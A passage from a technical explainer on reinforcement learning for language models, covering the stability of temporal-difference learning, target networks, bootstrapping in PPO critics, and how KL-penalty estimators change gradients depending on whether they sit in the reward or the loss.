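At the correct values, the sum is 0.25, because each move out of A changes the estimate by 0.5. Setting the derivatives to zero gives V(A) = 0.5, V(B) = 0.75 and V(C) = 0.25, which lowers the sum to 0.125. Training with the residual gradient therefore converges to wrong values for B and C, because they halve the loss.

To see where the error comes from, split the expected squared TD error in a state into two parts:

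E[δ²|s] = (E[δ|s])² + Var(δ|s)

The first part is the squared Bellman error, which is zero at the correct values. The second comes from the random next state, and training can reduce it by moving V(B) and V(C) closer together. The noisy target in the previous section had the same effect on the full gradient.

Gradient descent on the Bellman error alone requires the product E[δ|s] · E[∇δ|s]. If both factors are computed from the same sampled next state, the result also includes their covariance, which pulls B and C together. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same s, a requirement known as the double-sampling problem. A simulator can provide them if it can return to an earlier state. A language model can too, by sampling two next tokens after the same prefix, but the value network must then be evaluated on both.

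Double sampling doesn't help if two different states are forced to have the same value estimate. Suppose A is two states that share a parameter, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C. The next state is no longer random, so a second sample would be identical to the first. Minimising the Bellman error again gives values of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, while detached TD still gives 1 and 0.

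Detached TD is sometimes worse than minimising the Bellman error. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, gives examples with linear features in which each method beats the other. Minimising the Bellman error comes with a performance guarantee, which the TD fixed point lacks in general. In Scherrer's simulations, the TD solution was usually slightly better, but it was occasionally so bad that its average performance was worse.

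### How detached TD diverges

Two states are enough to make detached TD diverge. Let their features be 1 and 2, so that one parameter w gives them the values w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. If training uses only this transition, the loss is

½(w − 2γφ)²

This is the one-parameter loss from the previous section with a = 2γ and no constant. Each detached step multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), so w grows whenever γ is above ½, for the same reason that θ moved away from its fixed point when a was 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows from 10 to about 470 in 50 steps. Each step along the residual gradient instead multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², which shrinks it from 10 to about 0.4 in the same number of steps.

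The example depends on training never including the step from the second state. Suppose instead that this step ends the episode and training includes it as often as the first. The step's TD error is −2w and the second state's feature is 2, so it contributes −4w to the update. The total is (2γ − 5)w, which pulls w towards zero for every γ up to 1. Training on the policy's own episodes always includes these later steps, but off-policy training may leave them out.

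Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (values that share parameters) the deadly triad. On-policy training with linear features converges. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that it converges in expected value for tasks with episodes, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that it converges with probability one for continuing discounted tasks. Neither result covers neural networks, and even on-policy TD diverges in some contrived nonlinear examples.

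Off-policy training can also leave detached TD without a fixed point. If the transition in the two-state example gives a reward of 1, the fixed point is w = 1/(1 − 2γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.49 and −50 at γ = 0.51. At γ = 0.5 there is no fixed point.

### Target networks

A target network is an older copy of the value network, used to compute the targets. Training fits the current network to those targets for a while, then refreshes the copy. This method leaves the fixed points of detached TD unchanged and can make them stable.

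To see when it helps, let the second state lead back to itself, again without reward, and let training update both states equally often. Give the second state an extra parameter u, so the values are w and 2w + u. With γ = 0.9, the detached update is proportional to

(0.4w + 0.7u, −0.2w − 0.1u)

and spirals outward from zero. With a target network, both states have the same target, 0.9 times the frozen value of the second state. The two parameters can fit both targets exactly, so each complete fit multiplies the second state's value by 0.9, and both values go to zero.

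Without u, no choice of w fits both targets. The best compromise is 1.08 times the old w, so training diverges even with a target network. Having enough parameters therefore matters as well as having a target network, and *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) studies the two together.

*Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) shows the same pattern in Q-learning, a form of TD that estimates the value of each action and assumes the best action will follow. A target network prevents divergence in a well-known example of Baird's, which has as many features as state-action pairs. It fails to prevent divergence in another example, with two states and one parameter, when γ is above 5/6, which is also the threshold in the example without u.

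Chen and colleagues prevent divergence by truncating the target network's values at ±1/(1 − γ), a range that contains every possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the expected error is then at most an approximation error divided by 1 − γ, plus terms that longer training and smaller steps can make negligible. The estimates can still be poor. In the example without u, truncation at 10 stops a growing w at 5.4, so the estimates settle at 5.4 and 10, although the true values are both 0. Chen and colleagues also examine two earlier variants that use target networks and converge. They attribute the convergence to an implicit reduction in the discount factor, which makes these methods miss the correct values even when every state-action pair has its own parameter.

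How often to refresh the copy depends on the step size. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) shows that a target network refreshed after a fixed number of steps doesn't improve stability if the step size shrinks to zero. The trained network then changes so little between refreshes that the method behaves like ordinary detached TD. The paper also proves that if the step size stays above zero, as is common in practice, training with a target network converges in some cases where ordinary TD is unstable.

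### Gradient TD and regularisation

Gradient-TD methods keep the TD fixed point and replace the update with true gradient descent on a different objective. For linear features, the objective is

E[δx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δx]

It is zero exactly where the average detached update is zero. Its gradient is a product of averages, which would normally raise the double-sampling problem again. One version, TDC, avoids this by learning a second set of weights v that predicts the TD error from the current features. The two updates are

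v ← v + β(δ − v·x)x

θ ← θ + α[δx − γ(v·x)x′]

In the example with A, B and C, the predicted error is zero at the correct values, so the correction disappears and TDC keeps 1 and 0. In the two-state example, the prediction approaches (2γ − 1)w and the step becomes −α(2γ − 1)²w, so w converges. TDC therefore works on both examples, but it needs a second step size and is often slower than detached TD.

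The method adds no bias to the TD fixed point, but it doesn't remove any error the fixed point already has. For linear on-policy TD, that error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the best possible approximation error. Extending gradient TD to Q-learning makes the objective nonconvex. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantees for that version only establish convergence to a stationary point and don't bound the error in the values.

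Regularisation adds a penalty on the parameters, such as ½cw². In the two-state example with a reward of 1, the fixed point becomes 1/(1 − 2γ + c), and it is stable if c is above 2γ − 1. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, training converges to w = 5. Without the penalty, the fixed point is −1.25, so here the penalty stabilises training but also reverses the sign of the fixed point.

### A convergence result for wide networks

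Convergence guarantees for neural networks remain limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists as one weakness of reinforcement learning that it lacks global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, where every state has its own entry. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, October 2026) gives a result for networks with a single hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many neurons. In this "mean-field" limit, a probability distribution over the parameters of one neuron describes the whole network.

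Their version of detached TD adds a quadratic penalty of strength c and random noise of strength τ to the parameters. The analysis compares two quantities:

- ρτ is the rate at which training would settle if the target stayed fixed. The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which describes how quickly noisy dynamics forget their starting point.
- L_p measures how strongly a change in the network affects the loss through the target. It equals γ times the average of a product, the neuron's greatest sensitivity to its parameters in state s times the same quantity in state s′.

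The convergence theorem requires

ρτ > L_p

When L_p/(ρτ) < 1, fitting the network fully to its own current target is a contraction that multiplies the distance between any two networks by at most L_p/(ρτ). There is therefore exactly one fixed point, and training converges to it exponentially at rate ρτ − L_p. The condition has the same form as εk/m < 1 for repeated retraining, with L_p in place of εk and ρτ in place of m.

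The penalty and noise shift the fixed point away from the true values. If the data follow the policy's own long-run distribution of states, and the network can represent the true values exactly, then

mean squared error ≤ τ/(1 − γ) · KL(q‖g)

Here q is a distribution of neurons that produces the true values, and g is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ/c. If no such q exists, the general bound also includes the network's approximation error, multiplied by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

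One way to guarantee ρτ > L_p is to make c larger than L_p plus a constant that depends on the size of the TD errors and the curvature of the neurons. But a larger c makes g narrower, and once c is large, τ · KL(q‖g) grows roughly in proportion to c. The settings that guarantee convergence can therefore make the bound on the bias too loose to be useful.

Settai and colleagues extend the convergence theorem to an off-policy form of Q-learning, with an error bound that loosens as the least-sampled state-action pair becomes rarer. They also trained finite networks to evaluate fixed policies in simplified versions of two Atari games. In Asterix, the squared TD error fell and then rose without regularisation, and regularisation suppressed the rise. In Breakout, training was stable even without regularisation. They did not estimate ρ or L_p in these experiments, and their theorems assume infinite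 width and continuous time, so the results don't show whether a practical network meets the condition.

### Critics in language-model PPO

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward after each prefix of a response. For language models, the reward R normally arrives only at the last token, and γ is 1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes the advantage of token t from the critic's TD errors:

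A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is a single TD error. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave R − V(s_t).

The critic's training target is V(s_t) + A_t, which the program stores as a constant. If n tokens remain, the target equals

(1 − λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λⁿ⁻²V(s_{t+n−1})] + λⁿ⁻¹R

At λ = 1, the target is just R, which contains none of the critic's predictions, so there is nothing to detach and the dropped term is zero. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recommends λ = 1 for the critic for this reason, and because smaller values weaken the reward signal. At the common setting of 0.95, the reward's weight falls to about 0.006 over 100 tokens, as *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. In a long response, the critic's early estimates are then trained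 almost entirely on its later ones.

Training a critic towards its own predictions doesn't necessarily change where it converges. If every prefix had its own parameter and the policy stayed fixed, every λ would lead to the same correct values. A small λ mainly slows convergence, because information about the reward takes many rounds of updates to reach earlier prefixes. Meanwhile, the policy trains on whatever estimates the critic has at the time. PPO also reuses slightly old samples, which introduces error that corrections such as V-trace address.

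### How critic errors reach the policy

Write the critic's estimate as the true value plus an error e(s). At λ = 1, the advantage contains only −e(s_t), which the prefix determines before the policy chooses the next token. By the zero-mean identity, this error has no effect on the expected policy update. At smaller λ, the advantage also contains

(1 − λ)[e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + …]

These errors depend on the chosen token, so they don't average out. The policy learns to prefer tokens that lead to prefixes the critic overrates. Yuan and colleagues state that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly removes the baseline V(s_t) but leaves the critic's later estimates in the returns, so the statement holds in general only at λ = 1.

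They also describe a case where critic errors ruined training. Practitioners often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer, which gives early tokens large positive advantages. In their experiments, responses became much shorter at the start of training and accuracy fell, even though the reward came from a rule that checked only the answer.

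This can favour short responses. For example, suppose the critic underestimates the current prefix by 1, and the response will earn the same reward whether it ends now or after 100 more tokens. Ending now gives an advantage of 1. If the response continues and the estimate rises by 0.01 per token, the advantage at λ = 0.95 is only 0.20, because later increases count for less. The update therefore favours ending the response. At λ = 1, both choices have an advantage of 1.

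### Ablations on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues changed PPO in two ways. Before training the policy, they trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, with λ = 1. They then used separate values of λ during policy training, 1 for the critic and usually 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO* kept both changes, made the policy's λ depend on response length, and added four changes unrelated to the critic's targets. Both projects trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts. Its two columns are not directly comparable because the training setups and test questions differ.

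| Training method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | – | 45 |

Critic pretraining made the largest difference. Without it, the model in the *VAPO* experiment collapsed much as it did under standard PPO, even though the critic's targets used λ = 1. An inaccurate critic can still harm the policy when its training target is sound. Yuan and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, they measured scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 for critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps, and suggested that the critic with the most pretraining had overfitted.

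In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the scores without separate λ values match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks on AIME and a science test, but not on a programming test. If both sets of scores come from the same run, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 reflects removing bootstrapping from the policy's advantages, not from the critic's targets. With the critic at λ = 1, the policy scored 34.3 with its own λ at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Some bootstrapping therefore helped the policy, presumably because the reduction in variance outweighed the bias.

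The drop from 60 to 33 in *VAPO* is better evidence about the critic, because the paper attributes it to the reward signal decaying over long responses. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from slow learning and how much from a shifted or unstable fixed point.

*VAPO* sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l) for a response of l tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The stated reason is that a fixed λ of 0.95 gives the final reward almost no weight in long responses. The formula changes the advantage's effective horizon from about 20 tokens to about 5% of the response, but the reward's weight at the first token is still only about two billionths, whatever the length. The policy therefore still depends on the critic for nearly all of its signal at early tokens, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the accuracy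 of the value estimates among the method's open problems.

Removing bootstrapping from both networks is simpler, but it may lose the main benefit of having a critic. *VAPO* reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that used complete returns instead of GAE, only matched methods that have no critic and use a group's average reward as the baseline. DAPO, the best of these methods in the *VAPO* comparison, scored 50.

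## The KL penalty placed in the reward or in the loss

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, but a training program can't compute the penalty exactly because KL(π‖π_ref) is a sum over every possible response. The program instead estimates the penalty from sampled responses. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a detached number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

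The full gradient of the KL penalty has two terms, and each placement drops one of them. If the estimate k(y) is in the reward, the program detaches it, so only the sampling term, E[k ∇log π], remains. If it is in the loss, automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the sampling, so only the direct term, E[∇k], remains. An estimate whose average equals the KL can therefore still give the wrong gradient.

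### Three estimates of one divergence

Most programs use one of three estimates, which John Schulman compared in a 2020 note. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½(log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 under π is the reverse KL by definition. k3 adds the term u − 1 to k1, and this term averages to zero because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so k3 has the same average. The average of k2 is different, but only slightly when the two policies are close.

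In the earlier example, where π has moved from an even π_ref to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Response with π = 0.9 | Response with π = 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 is negative for any response that π produces less often than π_ref does. When the policies are close, positive and negative samples mostly cancel, which makes k1 a noisy estimate of a small number. k3 is never negative. In Schulman's test with two nearly identical normal distributions, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, and that of k3 was 1.4 times.

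This is the usual argument for k3, and GRPO, the method used to train the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, puts k3 in the loss. But training uses the gradient, and the argument is about how well k3 estimates the value of the divergence.

### The gradient from each placement

Differentiating the estimates for a single response gives

∇k1 = ∇log π

∇k2 = k1 ∇log π

∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇log π

In the loss, k1 contributes E[∇log π], which is zero. k2 contributes E[k1 ∇log π], which is the full gradient of the reverse KL, since the direct term of the log-ratio is zero. For k3, the 1 averages to zero and the rest is

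−E[u ∇log π] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

So k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, even though its value estimates the reverse KL.

When the KL penalty is in the reward, each estimate multiplies ∇log π. k1 gives E[k1 ∇log π], which is the reverse-KL gradient. k3 equals k1 + u − 1, so it gives the reverse-KL gradient plus E[u ∇log π], the negative of the forward-KL gradient. k2 gives ½E[k1² ∇log π], which is not the gradient of either divergence.

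| Estimate | Expected gradient in the reward | Expected gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0 |
| k2 | ½E[k1² ∇log π] | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k3 | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) |

For k1 and k3, the two entries in the row add up to the reverse-KL gradient, because they are the two parts of the gradient of the estimator's average, which equals the reverse KL divergence. For k2 they don't, because its average isn't the KL divergence, though k2 still gives the reverse-KL gradient when it is placed in the loss.

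Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent when the samples come from the current policy. For a single response, the two versions look like this:

```python
log_ratio = logp - ref_logp

# k1 in the reward
loss = -(score - beta * log_ratio.detach()) * logp

# k2 in the loss
loss = -score * logp + beta * 0.5 * log_ratio**2
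```

Both placements produce the same gradient for every sample. They can behave differently in a full training program, because any processing of the rewards also applies to a penalty in the reward. For example, dividing rewards by their standard deviation rescales a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss.

Tang and Munos show how little the value of an estimate determines about its gradient. They consider the family

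k1 + λ(u − 1)

For every λ, the estimator's average is the reverse KL. When the estimator is placed in the loss, its expected gradient is λ∇KL(π_ref‖π). With λ = 0 there is no penalty, with λ = 1 the estimate is k3, and with λ = 2 the penalty is twice as strong. A negative λ would push the policy away from π_ref. Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 in the loss incidental because it comes entirely from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise.

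### Where training ends with two responses

To see what these gradients do to the result, return to the problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and an even reference policy, and set β = 0.5. As before, p is the probability of the better response and θ its log-odds. The gradient of the reverse KL with respect to θ is p(1 − p)θ, and that of the forward KL is p − ½. Starting from π_ref, training ends as follows:

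| Penalty | Expected update to θ | Final p |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | p(1 − p)(1 − θ/2) | 0.881 |
| k3 in loss | p(1 − p) − ½(p − ½) | 0.809 |
| k1 in loss | p(1 − p) | 1 |
| k3 in reward | p(1 − p)(1 − θ/2) + ½(p − ½) | 1 |

Only the setup in the first row solves the stated objective. With k3 in the loss, the policy converges to p = 0.809, where the full gradient is still 0.043, so the fixed point has moved. With k1 in the loss, nothing opposes the reward, and the policy ends at p = 1, as it would with β = 0. It also ends at 1 with k2 in the reward.

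The forward-KL penalty has its own exact solution, which Tang and Munos give as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reverse-KL solution changes exponentially with the reward, while this one changes only as a reciprocal. The difference is tiny when the penalty is strong, and at β = 5 both divergences give p = 0.550. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL gives the worse response a probability of 0.00005 and the forward KL gives it 0.048, about a thousand times as much.

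In this example, the forward KL pulls harder towards π_ref at every p except ½. Liu and colleagues still call k3 in the loss the weaker constraint, because its coefficient 1 − u can't exceed 1 for a response that π overproduces, while k1 can grow without limit. The two statements are compatible because the forward KL's strong pull comes from rare samples.

Suppose p has reached 0.99. With k3 in the loss, a sample of the better response produces a penalty gradient of 0.005, and a sample of the worse one produces 48.5. With k2, the gradients are 0.007 and 3.9. A batch of eight responses contains no example of the worse response 92% of the time. In those batches k3 gives a smaller gradient than k2, and in the rest it gives a much larger one. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the coefficient 1 − u equals the chi-squared divergence between π_ref and π, which can be very large or infinite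 when π assigns little or no probability to responses that π_ref produces.

They also discuss an alternative with a bounded coefficient, π(y) − π_ref(y), which the developers of MiniMax-01 used. It comes from penalising the squared difference between the probabilities. The bound prevents extremely large steps, but it also limits how much reward the penalty can offset. In the two-response example, it can't stop p from reaching 1 unless β is above 1.

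### Why k3 in the reward can drive a policy away from its reference

The last row of the table ends at the same place as training without a penalty, but it gets there differently. k3 in the reward follows the gradient of

KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π)

To see what this penalty does by itself, suppose both responses earn the same reward. The expected update to θ is then

β[(p − ½) − p(1 − p)θ]

It is zero at π_ref, where p = ½ and θ = 0. Near that point it is approximately βθ³/24, which has the same sign as θ, so a policy that has moved slightly towards either response moves further towards it, slowly at first. π_ref is therefore an unstable fixed point, and the penalty meant to keep the policy there pushes it away.

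As p approaches 1, only the forward KL grows without limit, so the penalty has no minimum, and the expected update to θ approaches β/2 instead of weakening to zero.

At π = (0.9, 0.1), k3 is 2.391 for the less likely response and 0.143 for the more likely one. Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalises the less likely response far more, so the policy produces it even less often. k1 is −1.609 for the same response, so subtracting it raises the reward and the policy produces that response more often.

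With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, there is also a threshold at p = 0.107. Below it, the push away from π_ref is stronger than the reward, and training converges to the worse response. If the reference policy is uneven, the penalty pulls the policy toward π_ref from one side and pushes it away on the other, but it still has no minimum.

The repelling fixed point and the unbounded penalty may explain a collapse reported by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) in language models trained with k3 in the reward. Their paper, *A Comedy of Estimators*, derives the difference between the two KL gradients and attributes the collapse to the gradient's high bias and variance. The explanation given here is not a finding of that paper, and it is derived for a single decision. A language model makes many decisions with shared parameters, so it may not account for the whole collapse.

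### The effect of a token on later tokens

So far, each response has been a single choice. A language model chooses one token at a time, and the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over tokens:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t KL_t]

Here KL_t compares the two next-token distributions after the prefix that π has generated. Choosing token t affects this sum in two ways. It contributes to KL_t, and it determines the prefix for every later comparison. If ℓ_s is the log-ratio for token s, the full gradient is

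E[Σ_t ∇log π(y_t) · (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T)]

A loss that sums k2 over tokens produces only the ℓ_t part. The program treats the prefixes as fixed data, so the update ignores each token's effect on later penalties. Liu and colleagues proved the equivalence by treating the whole response as one action, so their result doesn't cover a per-token loss.

The omission can change which token the policy makes more likely. Suppose the first token is A or B, with equal probability under π_ref, and β = 0.5. After A, the reward is always 0.8. After B, the policy has the same two-response choice as before, where it settles at 0.881 with a penalty of 0.164. The average reward after B is therefore 0.881, which is higher than A's, but subtracting the penalty lowers it to 0.717, which is below A's.

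The full gradient compares 0.717 with 0.8, and the probability of B converges to 0.46. The token-level loss compares 0.881 with 0.8, and the probability converges to 0.54, so the policy favours B even though its extra reward is smaller than the KL penalty incurred to obtain it.

Placing k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's return includes the penalties of all later tokens. If the program penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio, the gradient again omits that token's effect on later penalties. With k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos point out that the token-level gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. It is the gradient of a forward KL at each token, but on prefixes sampled from π, whereas the forward KL between whole responses requires prefixes sampled from π_ref.

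The missing part is small close to π_ref. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* for a frozen model steered by adding a vector to its internal state at each token, just before the final layer. The effect on the current token's divergence is proportional to the size of the added vector. The effect through later tokens is at most a constant times the sum of the squared sizes of the later vectors. Halving all the vectors halves the first effect and cuts the bound on the second to a quarter. The bound still grows with the number of later tokens, and the theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning, where one set of parameters affects every token.

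### Tests in small problems and language models

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on problems with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact answer. They drew reference policies and rewards at random, used four samples per step, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

In training on the penalty alone, the divergence from the target rose over time with k1 in the loss, probably because the zero-mean noise made the parameters drift. With k3 in the loss, the divergence fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When rewards were added, the correct gradient brought the policy close to π*, and closer with more samples per step. With k3 in the loss, the distance to π* leveled off at a higher value, and more samples didn't reduce it, because the policy was converging to the forward-KL solution instead.

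The difference was much smaller when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. They plotted reward against KL(π‖π_ref), and at β = 0.001 the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves. k1 in the loss gained the least reward for a given divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to π_ref that the two divergences were nearly equal.

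In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL, starting from a large divergence. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only a little, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Including each token's effect on later tokens in the gradient reduced it faster, and making that gradient estimate less noisy helped further.

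Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems, always with fresh samples and β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to π_ref than with k3, and rewards and response lengths varied less. The exact two-response calculation ranks k2 and k3 the other way, but the observed order is expected when batches seldom contain neglected responses.

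Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3, placing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions, using five responses per problem and the leave-one-out baseline. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.

k1 in the loss was less harmless than in the smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues. Llama became unstable at every value of β except 0.1. Qwen trained stably at 0.05, with results similar to training without a penalty, but not at 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-mean term adds enough variance to cause this. It has the same effect as subtracting β from every advantage, so at β = 1 it shifts the baseline by as much as the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer.

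With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every β. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably. After 250 steps, k1 in the reward scored higher in both models. The table gives the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

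Training with a biased gradient can therefore run smoothly and still produce a worse model. With k3 in the loss, the training curve shows no failure because the updates have their own stable fixed point.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of the dropped term most directly by putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for both k1 and k3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Both versions performed about as well as k1 in the reward only, and all three beat k3 in the loss only. On the science questions, k3 in both places did best. Because k3 did well once the missing sampling term was restored, the estimate itself did not cause the lower scores of k3 in the loss only.

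It is less clear which part of the missing term matters. Restoring the term changes the forward KL back to the reverse KL and also includes each token's effect on later ones. Testing token-level k2 in the loss would have separated these two changes, but Shah and colleagues left k2 out of their study.

Some of the gap at equal β could also come from a penalty that was too strong. Both stable methods scored higher with a smaller β, and the same β doesn't produce the same distance from π_ref in the two methods. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and they found little difference. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy during training and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

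In another experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a KL penalty worked best. Putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

### Samples from an older policy

Many programs take several steps on each batch, or generate responses with a copy of the policy that lags behind. The samples then come from an older policy π_old, and the zero-mean identity no longer applies. For k1 in the loss, the expected gradient becomes

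E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π)

Gradient descent on this loss increases KL(π_old‖π), so a term that did nothing on average now pushes the policy away from the one that generated the samples. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that k1 in the loss became more unstable when they split each batch into four steps, while k1 in the reward remained stable.

The usual correction is to multiply each term by the importance weight w = π/π_old. Programs generally apply this weight to the reward part of the loss, including any penalty inside the reward. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that GRPO leaves the weight out of the KL term. The paper's corrected estimate is w · k3, averaged over samples from π_old.

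Whether to detach the weight depends on the estimate. If the program differentiates w as well, the product rule gives

∇(w k3) = w(k3 + 1 − u) ∇log π = w k1 ∇log π

∇(w k2) = w(k2 + k1) ∇log π

When gradients flow through w, the k3 penalty gives the reverse-KL gradient on average over the old samples, while the gradient of the k2 penalty has an extra term containing k2. Detaching w removes that term and makes the k2 gradient correct, but it turns k3 back into the forward-KL penalty.

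In the two-response example, suppose every sample comes from π_ref and the program weights the reward part correctly. Training then converges to these values of p, where 0.881 is correct:

| Weight on the KL term | k2 in loss | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.740 |
| Detached | 0.881 | 0.809 |
| Differentiated | 1 | 0.881 |

When the samples come from the current policy, the weight equals 1, but it still has a gradient if the code computes it as exp(log π − sg(log π)), the same factor that corrected higher derivatives in the coin example. Multiplying k3 by this factor changes the penalty in the loss from the forward KL to the reverse KL without changing the loss value.

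Liu and colleagues propose a different correction. They convert a penalty in the loss into the detached coefficient that gives the same gradient on fresh samples. This coefficient is k1 for k2 and 1 − u for k3. They then multiply it by the importance weight and apply the clipping PPO uses for rewards. This corrects the sampling but keeps the direction of the original gradient. The target of their version of k3 is therefore still 0.809, while the target of the version from Zhang and colleagues is 0.881. Liu and colleagues recommend k2 for this reason.

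Both calculations assume a single decision and leave out clipping. In a language model, the weight usually covers only the current token, so the prefixes still come from the old policy and the effect on later tokens is still missing. A weight for the whole response would correct for the old policy's prefixes, but it is a product of hundreds or thousands of ratios and can vary enormously.

Zhang and colleagues report that their full method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on two years of the AIME competition. The method also changes the clipping and refreshes the reference policy during training, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the KL correction alone.

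Shah and colleagues also tested training with generation running separately and lagging behind the updates. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with lag settings of 5, 10 and 20 and β = 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH with a lag setting of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. These results support k1 in the reward as a practical choice, but they don't show that it reaches π*, because none of these versions has an unbiased gradient for whole responses when the samples are old.

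### What DeepSeek-V3.2 and training libraries use

DeepSeek changed its KL penalty after GRPO. The DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report (2025) multiplies k3 by π/π_old, the same correction that Zhang and colleagues propose. An implementation of this formula produces the reverse-KL gradient only if it doesn't detach the weight π/π_old.

Training libraries leave much of the choice to the user. Shah and colleagues list settings that put k1 in the reward. In VeRL and SkyRL, the user turns on the KL penalty in the reward and selects the log-ratio as the estimate, while in OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the separate KL loss off. Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss. Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct in 2025 as projects that these errors might affect. The name of an estimate in a configuration file doesn't identify the penalty, since k3 can mean a forward KL, a reverse KL or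 a push away from π_ref, depending on where the code puts it and what it detaches.

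## Advantages normalised within a group of responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) judges each response without a critic, by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most open-source projects dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1 because GRPO uses less memory, is simpler and doesn't depend on unreliable value estimates. GRPO also divides by two numbers, and both divisions can change what the policy learns.

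### How GRPO computes an advantage

For each prompt, a GRPO step works as follows:

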